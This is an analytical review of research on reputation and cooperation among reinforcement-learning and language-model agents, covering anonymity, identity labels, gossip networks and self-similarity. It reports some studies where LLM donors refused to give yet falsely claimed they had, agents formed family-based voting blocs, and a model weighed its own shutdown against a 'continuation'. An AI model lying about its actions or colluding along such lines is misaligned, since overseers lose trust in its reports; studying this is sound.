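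The effect of noise is harder to predict. An agent that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind should, if anything, clean a little extra, because the penalty for a shortfall is much larger than the penalty for an excess. But noise also makes the penalty harder to learn from, because it varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's own conduct. Without knowing which description is right, we can't say how much of the 29% fall the design made inevitable.

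The manipulation changed what an agent knew about the others. In the model, an agent's penalty does not depend on whether the others can see what it does. The agents that contributed less were therefore more like a person who gives less after losing sight of what everybody else is giving than one who stops helping because nobody is watching. Hughes and colleagues could reply that seeing others and being seen go together in the identifiable condition, where everyone sees the same contribution levels and an agent's reputation is its position relative to the average. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the agents identical colours while still calculating the penalty from accurate averages.

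The cleaning that remained under anonymity is equally hard to interpret. Anonymous agents still spent 299 steps per episode cleaning, but they had also trained with a weakened form of the penalty. Most learning algorithms don't cooperate in Clean Up at all without some added social motive, so the remaining cleaning probably comes from the weakened penalty and shouldn't count as cooperation that needs no reputation.

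### The match in turn-taking

Hughes and colleagues' model also reproduced the direction in which anonymity changed how people shared the cleaning, which is better evidence for the model than the fall itself. A group can keep the river clean by dividing it into territories or by taking turns, and the reward has no term for either. Among both people and agents, identifiable groups took turns more and were less territorial than anonymous ones. On a scale where 1 means that no two members' areas of the river overlapped, territoriality was 0.36 for identifiable people and 0.42 for anonymous people. For agents, it was 0.42 and 0.58. The researchers had not fitted the model to turn-taking or territoriality, so the agreement in direction counts in its favour.

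Their explanation is that turn-taking is easier to discover. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce, so a player in the orchard can learn to treat the departure as a signal to clean. Agents exploring at random will almost never stay within five separate territories, so they rarely get the experience that would teach them to do so.

The match is less impressive given the size of the human effect. To calculate the turn-taking score, the researchers list the order in which members enter the river. A visit gets 1 if the same member made the previous visit, 0.75 if one other visit came in between, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four or more. The score is 1 minus the average of these values, so a perfect rotation of five members scores 1 and a group in which one member makes every visit scores 0.

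A group with no rotation at all would score well above 0. Suppose that each of the five members is always equally likely to make the next visit. The chance that no other visit separates two visits by the same member is 1/5, the chance of exactly one is 4/25, and so on. Leaving aside first visits, the average value is

0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.102 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41,

which gives a score of about 0.59. People scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, so both results are close to what a random order would produce. The score also depends on how many members take part. If only four of the five ever visited the river, again in random order, it would be about 0.51. The small rise among people could therefore mean that more members shared the work, without anyone keeping to a rotation. The agents' 0.75 is clearly above chance. Agents that could identify each other did rotate,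 but the evidence that people did is thin.

The agents' rotation may also be less surprising given their reward, which penalizes unequal recent effort. Since no agent can clean and collect apples at the same time, this penalty seems likely to encourage turns. An agent's record of cleaning fades quickly, so after it returns to the orchard, its record soon drops below those of the agents that replaced it at the river. Its penalty then grows until it cleans again.

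The researchers' statistical analysis attributes 124 of the 265 points that agents lost, and 71 of the 245 that people lost, to reduced turn-taking. These estimates are based on correlations, since nobody made groups take turns to see whether their earnings would rise.

### Would other kinds of agent respond to anonymity?

Researchers had already found several ways to make agents cooperate in Clean Up. They can give agents a dislike of earning more than their peers, or have them aim for a particular ratio between their own reward and everyone else's. Agents can also learn to clean by imitating how "nice" the others are, by getting a bonus for influencing others' actions, or by signing contracts. Hughes and colleagues argue that none of these models predicts the human response to anonymity, because none requires an agent to tell the others apart. For example, an agent that dislikes inequality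 needs to know how rewards are distributed, but not which colour of agent received them.

But the reputation penalty doesn't depend on identities either. It depends on the agent's own level and the group average, which stays the same however the names are shuffled. If the researchers had hidden only the identities and left the contribution data intact, their own agents would have had no direct reason to clean less. And if they had corrupted the information a rival model depends on, agents built on that model would probably have changed their behaviour too. For example, an agent that imitates others' niceness has to see what the others do. The argument rests on reasoning about how the models work, and it would be much stronger if the researchers had trained the rival agents under the same two conditions.

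Hughes and colleagues don't claim that only their kind of model could reproduce the human results, or that reputation must be what sustains human cooperation in Clean Up. They also acknowledge that their agents start with common knowledge that cleaning is the behaviour to compare, which a real group would have to establish for itself.

### Learning to use a good or bad label

The Clean Up agents had a built-in concern for their reputation. Separate studies examine whether agents can learn to care about reputation from payoffs alone. These studies use a much simpler record, in which each agent has one public label, good or bad.

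Anastassacos, García and colleagues (*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained ten agents to play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. The agents used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. A central authority labeled each agent good or bad using a norm called stern judging. Under this norm, an agent becomes good by cooperating with a good partner or defecting on a bad one, and bad by doing the opposite. For comparison, the researchers also used a norm that labels every agent bad whatever it does, which amounts to removing reputation during training.

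When cooperation gave the partner five times what it cost, the two norms led to almost the same low level of cooperation. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful strategies instead of learning from their own experience, predict as much as 70% cooperation under stern judging with these payoffs. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the learners cooperated only about 40% of the time. A useful reputation system was available, but universal defection was still an equilibrium, and the agents usually ended up there. Removing the labels from such agents would hardly reduce cooperation, because the agents had never learned to use them.

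A label means nothing until agents respond to it, which is part of the difficulty. "Good" could equally mark the agents to avoid, and if half the population cooperates with agents labelled good while the other half avoids them, nobody gains by earning the label. The researchers solved this by replacing two of the ten learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners labelled good. The remaining eight then learned to cooperate reliably under stern judging, and most adopted the same rule. The researchers also tried a reward based on how well an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, because agents still responded to the labels differently. Combining the reward with fixed agents that made up only 5% of the population raised cooperation to at least 90%.

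Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, had more success with independent Q-learners. They trained 50 agents, a majority of 45 and a minority of 5, on a donation game in which the benefit was ten times the cost. Under stern judging, cooperation came close to the level theory predicts. Several other norms that are stable in theory did much worse, because the agents often failed to reach the cooperative equilibrium. With smaller benefits, stern judging also became unreliable, and the outcome depended heavily on how many agents started with a cooperative strategy.

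The model's design probably helped, because each agent credited a gift it received to its own most recent decision as a donor. This links receiving help to having given it, the connection an agent must discover before a reputation can motivate it. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents had to learn that connection through ordinary Q-learning.

More recent agents can learn how to judge others as well as how to act on those judgements. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten agents a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1. Each agent updated its ratings from its own encounters and from the ratings its neighbours shared. The agents learned from game rewards, with an added term that drew their ratings towards the neighbourhood average. They learned to cooperate in a donation game, while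 standard learners without any reputation mechanism learned to defect. Cooperation dropped noticeably when the researchers trained agents without the shared ratings. It never developed when agents could not update ratings from their own encounters, because the shared ratings then had no connection to anyone's conduct. Both changes were made in training and removed part of the agent itself as well as information, so they differ somewhat from hiding a record from an otherwise unchanged agent.

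Song and colleagues also placed one of their agents among nine players that followed fixed rules, seven of which took reputation into account and two of which cooperated unconditionally. The agent cooperated at a high rate with the seven and somewhat less with the two. It did not fully exploit those two, which the researchers attribute to the risk of damaging its reputation with the others. Strategic cooperation should look like this, and the researchers found it without hiding anything, by varying whether a partner's help depended on reputation.

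## When showing identity lowers cooperation

In Clean Up, groups cooperated more when their members could tell one another apart, but identity cues can also reduce cooperation. Learning agents in one experiment cooperated much less when they could see their opponents' index numbers, and groups of language models reached agreement less often when they could see each member's model family. Telling a model that it is playing against itself has raised its contributions in some cases and lowered them in others. The mechanism differs in each case, and the effect depends largely on what an agent can associate with the cue.

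### Index numbers and easy targets

In the partner-choice experiment by Son and colleagues, each of the 32 agents picks another agent every round and plays a prisoner's dilemma with it. The chosen agent has to play, so a popular agent may play many games in a round, while an agent nobody picks plays only one. Each player gets 0.2 if both cooperate and −0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.3 and the cooperator gets −0.3.

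Each agent has one neural network for choosing opponents and another for playing. Both networks receive the other agent's recent moves against any opponent and, in some conditions, its index number. The researchers trained 20 populations in each condition for 200,000 rounds and measured how often both players cooperated in the last 100.

With one past move visible, adding the index number lowered mutual cooperation to below 30% of games. Cooperation rose to about 40% early in training, then fell to 20% and kept falling slowly. With 5 or 10 past moves visible, agents that saw index numbers cooperated with each other in more than half of their games, a rate not significantly different from that of agents that didn't see them. A moderate difference could still exist, since 20 runs per condition leave wide margins of error.

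To see why a number might help exploiters, consider an agent that always defects and picks opponents whose last move was cooperation. Some of these are unconditional cooperators, from which it gets 0.3. Others are retaliators, which copy the last move on their opponent's record, so they defect on it and it gets −0.2. If a share r of them are retaliators, the defector's average payoff from the games it arranges is

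0.3 × (1 − r) − 0.2 × r = 0.3 − 0.5r.

An agent that always cooperates would get 0.2 from either type. Defecting therefore earns less than cooperating once more than a fifth of the apparent cooperators are retaliators, as long as the defector can't tell the two types apart. If the defector can learn that number 13 never retaliates, it can return to number 13 and collect 0.3 every time.

Longer histories also help exploiters choose targets, because a retaliator's record usually contains some defections and an unconditional cooperator's rarely does. When agents saw 5 or 10 moves without index numbers, exploitation surged for a while, and mutual cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to peak instead of about 50,000. It still ended up about as high, so the ability to find victims seems to delay cooperation without preventing it.

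Son and colleagues attribute the lasting damage to an unequal burden of learning. If five defectors keep choosing the same cooperator, each defector only has to learn to defect against one identifying number, while the victim has to learn to retaliate against five. Without numbers, the victim could learn a single rule, to defect against anyone whose last move was defection, from its games with any of the five. With numbers, its network can treat each opponent as a separate case, so a lesson about one may not carry over to the others. Defectors also have few opponents to learn about, because other agents tend to avoid them when choosing partners. A longer history gives the networks more information about conduct, so they rely less on the numbers and go back to learning general rules.

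The pattern of partner choice fits this explanation. Agents concentrated their choices more on a few partners when numbers were visible, and did so less when histories were longer. But the researchers gave the numbers to both networks, so they can't say whether the damage came from choosing victims or from playing against them. Training agents with numbers in only one network would separate the two effects. The numbers also made learning harder, since they supplied five of the seven inputs when only one move was visible. But slow learning alone would probably have made cooperation rise slowly, and cooperation was falling.

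These agents remember past games only through the changes training makes to their networks. They therefore need many games with the same opponent before an index number can support direct reciprocity, whereas a person or a language model can remember a betrayal after one game.

### Family labels in mixed groups

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 9, 12 or 25 language-model agents from three to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In a game called Leader Election, a group has 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, the group votes members out one at a time, by a majority of about two-thirds, until only a few are left. Each round, every agent votes and sends a message to two others.

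Neither game is a social dilemma, because the group succeeds or fails as a whole, and no agent earns points of its own or can gain by leaving the work to others. "Cooperation" here means reaching agreement, so a drop in it isn't evidence that the agents had been helping for selfish reasons. The prompts do leave some room for private motives. They describe the leader as the group's only direct channel to humans, and a model might care who gets that role or want to avoid removal.

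Every agent had an individual number in all conditions. The researchers varied only whether the prompt also gave each agent's model family and whether those labels were true or shuffled. In further runs they replaced the family names with colours.

To detect factions, the researchers recorded how often an agent that received a message then voted the same way as the sender. An algorithm grouped agents that tended to agree into clusters, and the researchers scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Without labels, scores against the true families ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With true labels, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion.

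Shuffling the labels showed that the agents were responding to the labels rather than to the models' real families. Clusters matched the false labels with scores of 0.18 to 0.69, and the real families with scores of 0.03 to 0.29. Colour labels also split the groups, with a score of 0.95 in one set of Exclusion games, so the models' opinions of particular developers can't be the whole explanation. Models found messages from their own family slightly more predictable with or without labels, but adding labels made agents more inclined to adopt the votes of peers who shared their label.

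The labels also made agreement slower and less likely:

| Game | Agents | Success, no labels | Success, shuffled labels | Success, true labels | Rounds, no labels | Rounds, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
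| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 57.5% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

Del Giudice and colleagues summarise this as a fall in average success from 96% to 81% over the first five rows. The drop ranged from 4 percentage points in the easiest game to more than 30 in Exclusion with 12 agents. Labelled groups also used about 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, the fragments of text that models generate. The researchers also had groups elect a member to answer a difficult science question for the group. With true labels, the share of correct answers fell from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of twelve.

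The voting rules help explain why factions hurt cooperation. A group of nine needs seven votes to elect a leader. If it has three families of three and each family backs its own candidate, two families together have only six votes, so a winner needs support from all three. The messages suggest that agents thought in terms of blocs. No message named a family when labels were hidden, but about 60% did in Leader Election games with true labels in groups of twelve. One agent described the election as a race between a Qwen-led coalition and a GPT front, and asked another to stop splitting the vote.

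The experiment doesn't establish whether cooperation fell because agents shared a label or just because they had one more fact to discuss. A useful control would give every agent a different colour, which would add the same amount of information without creating groups. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when agents lose their individual names, because they kept them throughout.

### Models told that they face themselves

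Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave models a partner's name but no track record. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 10 points each per round and a multiplier of 1.6, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to the contributor. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing a model with its own name. In both cases, its partner was actually a different model. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

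Models were also told to prioritise collective welfare, told to maximise their own payoff, or received neither instruction. The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed, in points out of 10, when it was told it was playing itself. It covers only games where both players had the same type of instruction. For the second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking models for their reasoning and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round.

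| Model | First experiment: collective | Neutral | Selfish | Second experiment: collective | Neutral | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, the name seemed to make collective models less generous and selfish models more generous. The increase among selfish models may be an error. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt for a selfish model facing itself left out the instruction to be selfish, while the prompt for one facing another agent included it. The main text lists the instruction in both. If the models received the appendix version, the missing instruction alone could have raised their contributions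 by 2 or 3 points. In the second experiment, all the selfish prompts in the appendix include the instruction, and the changes were small and went in both directions.

The fall among collective models doesn't have this problem, but it also shrank in the second experiment. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 still tended to give less to a supposed copy, each doing so in seven of the nine combinations of instructions, by 1.3 points at most. Llama 4 and Qwen3 showed no consistent direction. The first experiment's larger effect may have come partly from repeatedly reminding the models whom they were playing. In one game, Sonnet 4 counted seven reminders and took them as a sign of competitive framing, although such comments were rare.

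In a third experiment, Long and Teplica had four real copies of a model play together, and each contributed point returned only 0.4 to its giver. Collective Sonnet 4 agents gave up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies of themselves, and collective Llama 4 agents gave up to 1.5 more. Selfish Llama 4 agents gave less, selfish Qwen3 agents gave up to 2.5 more, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. This experiment differs from the earlier ones in group size, return per point, and whether the claim about playing copies was true, so it is hard to say why the effect reversed for Sonnet 4.

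### Why a copy might be a better partner

A selfish agent could have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself even in a single round that leaves no record. If the two reason alike, they will probably make the same choice, so an agent that cooperates can expect its partner to cooperate too. This argument is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, which counts an agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Under causal decision theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause its partner's.

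Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models follow this reasoning. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player, then had it play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in Tewolde and colleagues' version of the game. A model might treat the score p as the chance that its partner copies its choice, and assume that the partner otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when p is above 50%. If the model instead assumes that the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, defecting is worth 3 − 2p, and cooperating is better only when p is above 75%.

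Six of the nine models never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% but not at all at higher scores, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. So in many cases the cooperation looks self-interested and not dependent on reputation, and hiding records would leave it intact.

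Some models cooperated on very weak evidence of similarity. When Kundu and colleagues described the similarity score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as it rose. They also cite a separate finding that cooperation depends on whether a model expects its partner to reason the same way, rather than on whether the two are the same model. This could help explain the mixed results in Long and Teplica's games, since a shared name is only indirect evidence of shared reasoning and the models seldom mentioned that they were playing themselves.

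A model might also care about a copy for its own sake. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) had models in a simulation divide credits with a partner that would not learn of the decision. A model that ran out of credits would be shut down. GPT 5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork", though the descriptions were otherwise identical. Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly all partners as generously as itself, whether or not they were copies.

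Perrault and Wilder see the difference between "continuation" and "fork" as evidence that Sol gives some weight to the partner's welfare, because the choice of word should not change what Sol can gain from helping. But if Sol regards a continuation as itself, giving it credits may be more like saving them than being generous. The result shows that one word about identity can change a model's choice when its reputation is not at stake.

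### Names, records and group labels

A name is most useful to an agent when it is the only way to look up what a partner has done. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* tests this with agents that had played ten rounds in two arbitrary groups and kept a log. When the experimenter hid the group labels but left the individual names, most models still favoured members of their own group. This favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models when the same candidates appeared under new names. The agents had been using names to look up candidates in the log, and the new names weren't in it.

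In Son and colleagues' experiment, agents could see an opponent's record with or without the index number, so the number only let them treat particular opponents differently. Exploiters could do this more easily than their victims could. The harm to cooperation was no longer detectable when the record was long enough to be a better guide than the number.

A group label lets agents apply what they know about a group to members they have never met, but it can also conflict with an individual's record. In another test from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, the log showed that a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous. With labels hidden, 11 of the 15 models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. Showing the labels led GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to slightly favour the stingy insider.

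Labels matter most when models give up nothing by acting on them. When twelve models had to give all the points away, they favoured their own group on the basis of a label alone by a median of about 6 points out of 10, compared with about 2 when they could keep points. Voters in Leader Election also give up nothing by voting, so Del Giudice and colleagues may have found a larger effect than labels would have in a social dilemma, where cooperating requires a sacrifice.

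These effects make anonymity harder to use as a test of motives. Hiding a name that is linked to a record should reduce cooperation that depends on reputation, but hiding an index number that mainly helps exploiters, or a label that divides the group, can increase cooperation without making any agent less selfish. An experimenter who hides all of these at once may find no change because the effects cancel out.

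## Removing gossip and reputation records from language-model agents

Language-model agents can tell one another how a partner behaved, so an experimenter can create a reputation system by allowing gossip and remove it by preventing gossip. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in a donation game with and without gossip. Six of the models never helped anyone without gossip, but all eight helped more than half the time when gossip was allowed. This difference is far larger than in the Clean Up experiments. But the prompt told every agent to care only about its own payoff, so the result shows only how models behave when given a selfish goal.

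### One round of gossip

Zhu and colleagues call their system ALIGN, short for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. Nine agents play, each with a name and its own memory. A round has four steps:

1. The program pairs two agents at random and makes one the donor. No pair ever meets twice, and agents alternate between donor and recipient.
2. The donor sees the recipient's name, how many units each of them holds, its own past rounds and a log of public messages. It either gives up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5, or gives nothing.
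3. The recipient learns what the donor chose, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of fewer than 150 words.
4. The program adds the message to a permanent log, which all later donors can read before they decide.

In one game, a recipient called Luke chose "criticism" and wrote that Max's repeated defection "undermines trust and reduces potential gains for all".

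The comparison agents have the same decision module but no messages. Their prompt states that nobody else will observe the donor's action and that no message will follow. Removing gossip therefore removes both records and observability. The agents keep their names, but these are useless to a donor that has no log to look them up in and will never meet the same partner again.

Even without these records, an agent's holdings show exactly how many gifts it has made. This is because a gift costs the giver 1 unit and brings the recipient 5, and no agent can give more than four times in a run. If everyone starts with 10 units, for example, an agent that holds 18 must have received two gifts and made two. Agents could have built a reputation system on this, but the six models that never gave anything clearly didn't.

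Each run has nine agents, who can form 36 pairs, and lasts 36 rounds, so each agent decides as a donor only four times. Zhu and colleagues told agents in the "infinite-horizon" game that rounds would continue indefinitely, but stopped the game after round 36. They ran each condition five times.

### Eight models with and without gossip

The table shows the share of donors that helped in the game with no known end, with standard errors across the five runs.

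| Model | Type | No gossip | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.69 ± 0.24 |
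| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |

The errors for Gemini and Qwen3 are so large that some runs must have ended with nearly everyone helping and others with hardly anyone helping. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely than chat models, which sometimes help when they gain nothing from it. Their grouping is questionable, though, because two of the four reasoning models have "Instruct" in their names, a label developers usually give to versions that answer without a separate reasoning phase. The cleanest comparison is between the two DeepSeek entries, which are the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. Gossip raised cooperation from 0.00 to 0.94 in one mode and to 1.00 in the other, so reasoning made little difference here.

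The instructions limit what the test can show about motives. The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and defines its utility as its own expected payoff only. An agent that follows these instructions should refuse to help when nobody will hear of it, so any obedient model would produce the six zeros, however generous it might be by default. The instructions suit Zhu and colleagues' question, which was whether self-interested agents can sustain cooperation. To test whether a model has its own motives for helping, an experimenter would have to repeat both conditions without telling the model to be selfish.

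The main runs also gave agents a reasoning hint, which was to imagine changing a single move and ask whether this would raise their total payoff. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the hint from the gossip condition, average cooperation across the eight models barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.83, but some models' cooperation changed a lot. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 0.94 to 0.58, and Gemini rose from 0.60 to 0.91. Differences of this size between single models therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

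### Keeping the gossip and changing the incentives

If cooperation falls after gossip stops, the agents may have been helping because they calculated that it would benefit them, or talk of being judged may simply have made them more inclined to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues' other experiments help distinguish these explanations because they keep the gossip and vary whether helping is in the donor's interest. A selfish donor should never help in a game with a known last round. In a game without a known last round, at these payoffs, it has a reason to help only if the discount factor γ is at least 0.2.

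| Model, with gossip | Known last round | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
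| o4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behave almost exactly as a patient, selfish agent could in theory. They help when the future benefit of a good reputation outweighs what they give up, and refuse when it doesn't, even though the recipient will still publish a message about them. Their written reasoning is consistent with this: at γ = 0.1, a DeepSeek donor explained that it would lose less from the harm to its reputation than the unit it saved by refusing. This is strong evidence of strategic cooperation, and stronger than the fall in cooperation after gossip stopped, because the agents faced the same audience throughout.

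With gossip, GPT-4o Mini helped at least 96% of the time in all four columns, including the two where a selfish agent should refuse. Without gossip, it helped 36% of the time. Because it had ignored both the last round and the value of the future, it probably didn't stop helping because it worked out that a good reputation had lost its value. It may have helped earlier because it was told in the prompt that the recipient would publish a message, or because the log already contained friendly messages. A fall in helping after reputation removal therefore doesn't by itself establish that an agent was calculating its own interest.

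Two details limit the results for games with a known end. First, the hint for those games recommends backward induction, which nearly gives away the selfish answer, and Zhu and colleagues tested dropping hints only in games without a known end. Second, they report that GPT-4o Mini helped 23% of the time in a finite game without gossip, while the other seven models never helped. The 23% looks like a copying error because its whole row is identical to one for another game, and the row's average reward of 0.90 per round is about twice what a 23% rate of giving would produce in the donation game.

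The other game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each of five agents meets every other agent once. In this game, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 95% of the time with gossip and 91% without it, a much smaller drop than in the donation game.

The pattern between models reversed in a simulated market. Six sellers choose whether to supply high or low quality, and six buyers choose a customised product, a standard one or nothing. Low quality always earns the seller one extra unit. In the gossip condition, buyers publish reviews. o4-mini, which gave nothing in the donation game when nobody would hear of it, supplied high quality 82% of the time without reviews and 83% with them. In the o4-mini market, reviews mainly affected the buyers, whose purchases of the more expensive customised product rose from 27% to 72%. GPT-4o Mini gave most freely in the donation game but was the worst seller, supplying high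 quality only 13% of the time with reviews and never without them. The wording may be part of the reason, since the donation prompt labels the generous option "cooperate" and the market prompt labels it "H".

### Records without an agreed meaning

In another set of runs, Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, nobody told the agents what the digits meant. In the other, they all knew that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning.

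| Model | Written gossip | Digits, no agreed meaning | Digits, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
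| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The experimenters removed very little in the condition shown in the middle column. Recipients still reported on every donor, and everyone still saw the reports. One o4-mini donor refused to give, reasoning that signals couldn't enforce anything if nobody had learned to interpret them. Reinforcement learners had the same trouble with good and bad labels in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment. They had a reason to earn good labels only if other agents already responded to them. Language models can interpret a record written in words without first learning what it means in the game, because they were trained on a great deal of text about praise and blame. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on this training.

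They also argue that digits can't fully replace written gossip, even when everyone knows what the digits mean. The evidence for this is weak. Four models did worse with digits, but each gap was at most about 1.2 times its standard error, and the other four models did at least as well with digits as with written gossip.

Records can also be false. Gemini once praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3 once condemned a donor that had given. Cooperation survived such errors in the main runs but was more fragile when donors could publish their own accounts alongside the recipients'. Cooperation then fell to 0.15 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.00 for Qwen3, and many donors refused to give but claimed they had. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini kept helping in at least 94% of rounds and nearly always told the truth. Their donors reasoned that a recipient would expose a lie.

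Public gossip alone did not sustain cooperation in two of the eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested. When they kept the message log but removed the private reflections that agents wrote after each round and reread later, Kimi and Qwen3 stopped cooperating completely, while the other six models cooperated at least 97% of the time. An experimenter who cleared an agent's memory along with its partners' records could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

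### RepuNet and its altruists

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a reputation system for multi-agent systems (MASs) in which agents can meet more than once. After an encounter, each agent assesses itself, writes a short assessment of its partner, and scores the partner from −1 to 1. It may then gossip about the partner to one listener of its choice, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for later rounds.

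Ren and colleagues tested twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini in three scenarios, removing gossip and reputations separately and together. The first scenario was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join a scheme that saves electricity but makes their homes less comfortable. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment, received the investor's money, which doubled, and then either kept to the agreement or broke it. The table shows average cooperation in the last five rounds, over five runs.

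| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputations, no gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip, no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Cooperation was below 20% only when both gossip and reputations were removed, although the paper's text gives that figure for removing reputations. With gossip alone, average cooperation ranged from 26% to 46%, and the investment figure varied widely between runs (± 0.34). In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also dropped in two other models, from 0.95 with the full system to 0.10 with neither component for Qwen3 plus, and from 0.95 to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

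Removing gossip alone made little difference in RepuNet, whereas in ALIGN it ended most cooperation. RepuNet agents can meet a partner again and consult their own assessment of it, but an ALIGN donor without gossip can judge a partner only by its holdings. RepuNet's gossip was also about 90% positive in the electricity scenario, so it can't have included many warnings.

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet includes altruists from the start. The prompts do describe ten of the twenty agents as rational and self-interested and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. The objection is fair if the question is whether reputation can produce cooperation among purely selfish agents. But including altruists also makes the removal more informative. Without RepuNet, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 9%. If all agents played equally often, the altruists cooperated no more than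 about 18% of the time, even if they did all the cooperating. So agents instructed to seek mutual benefit had mostly stopped cooperating too. This may have been self-protection, since even a cooperative agent has reason to be careful when it can't tell who will exploit it.

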